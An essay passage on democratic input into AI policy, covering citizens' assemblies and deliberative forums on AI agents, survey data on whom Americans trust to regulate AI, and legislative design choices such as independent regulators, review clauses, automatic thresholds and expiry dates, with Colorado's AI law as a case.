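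In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but less wary if a person had to approve the final step. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but doesn't commit the company to changing any product.

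The same month, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Universities organised that assembly, so no legislature had to respond to its proposals. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended a national assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has a good precedent in an earlier assembly of 99 citizens, which recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee considered its report, and 66% of voters supported ending the ban in a 2018 referendum.

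Whoever chooses the information and the question can influence the result. Smajdor argues that in the Nuffield Council's embryo review, which drew on a citizens' summit of 110 people, the public heard about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who would gain from it. Companies that sponsor a forum on AI agents also have a reason to ask how people want to use agents rather than whether the companies should sell them. Academics and non-profit groups vetted the Stanford forum's briefing, which helps with accuracy but doesn't change who chose the subject.

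The people who attend are unusual too. Fewer than 1% of Taiwan's text messages produced a usable reply. Organisers can match a sample to the population by age, sex and region, but people who spend a Saturday discussing AI probably care more about it than most people do. Control groups help show whether discussion changed opinions, but not whether the participants were typical to begin with.

Small assemblies are also imprecise. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error is about 9 points for 110 people and 15 for 40, so a 60–40 vote among 40 people doesn't reliably show what a country would decide. The embryologist Norah Fogarty replies that 110 is a normal size for such events. That size is reasonable if legislators use assemblies to learn why people hold their views and what conditions they attach to them, and use larger surveys to measure how many people hold each view.

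It is less clear whether the effects last. Participants may return to their old views, and voters who never attended will still react to the next campaign advert. Organisers could test this by interviewing participants and controls again after a year. But a legislature doesn't need the effects to last if it only wants to know what people would accept once they understood the choice.

Assemblies are better at setting aims than at designing rules. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens can develop good norms about safety and responsibility but aren't suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which requires specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. The participants who wanted a person to approve an agent's final step gave regulators a clear aim, but engineers would still have to work out how to stop users from clicking "approve" without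 reading.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

In October 2026, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% of respondents trusted none of those listed.

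Independent experts were the most popular choice, but about half of Americans didn't pick them even when they could pick three options. Experts also can't regulate anyone by themselves. Somebody has to appoint and pay them, and only a government can give them the legal power to stop a release.

The practical way to turn broad demands into rules is to give the job to a public authority whose members and testers are independent of both ministers and companies, much like the British embryo authority. That independence would also address the worry about biased officials that 69% of the Maryland respondents found convincing. Fixed, overlapping terms could help too, because a new president couldn't replace all the members at once. Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in federal AI regulation moved in opposite directions when the presidency changed hands, and it might shift less with such an authority.

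### Rules for a public that reacts to policy

An AI authority should make its work easy to see, because people who notice only part of a policy keep asking for more. It could publish a short yearly report on how many models it tested, how many it held back, how many serious incidents companies reported, and what compliance cost.

Such figures can mislead. Reported incidents may rise only because companies have become better at reporting them. And if more incidents lead to stricter rules, companies will be tempted to classify serious incidents as minor. The authority would need to audit their records and protect employees who report problems, which costs money.

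Scheduled reviews let legislators change a law without fighting over it after every poll or accident. If they know they will revisit the rules in three years, they can wait to see whether a fall in public demand for regulation means people are satisfied or have turned against the law. But every review also gives companies another chance to weaken the law, probably when satisfied voters have stopped paying attention.

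Reopening a law can delay it, as happened in Colorado. Legislators passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and the governor wanted changes before it took effect. According to Governing, an attempt to revise the law in August 2025 failed largely over who would be liable for discriminatory decisions. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado special session leads further delay states AI law* reports that technology companies wouldn't accept the proposed deal, so legislators postponed the law instead. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes how a working group reached what the governor called a unanimous agreement in 2026.

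Colorado's replacement AI law no longer requires companies that use AI to write detailed risk policies or complete long impact assessments, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It relies on the state's existing discrimination laws instead. The new law may be more practical, but Colorado dropped the original duties before anyone could see whether they worked. A review clause could prevent this by forbidding changes until the rules have been in force for a year and the regulator has published the results.

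Automatic thresholds change the rules without a new vote. For example, a law could require stronger security as soon as an outside test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network. It could also loosen the rules by requiring tests every two years instead of every year once a type of model has passed three in a row. Because these changes depend on the technology rather than on last year's polls, they avoid the delay that makes governments overshoot.

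Developers can aim to keep a model just below a threshold, and a mistake in a formula repeats itself until someone corrects it. In 1972 Congress tied Social Security pensions to prices so that it wouldn't have to vote on every increase. The formula counted inflation twice for future retirees, and Congress didn't fix the mistake until 1977. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the Commission change that number as the technology develops. That makes corrections faster, but it also gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission.

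An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider whether a law is worth keeping, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. For AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates only on technical details, such as a computing threshold or a list of tests, and not on the law's aim or the regulator's powers. If the regulator missed the deadline for replacing a test, the old test could stay in force until the new one was ready, so that companies would gain nothing by delaying the replacement.
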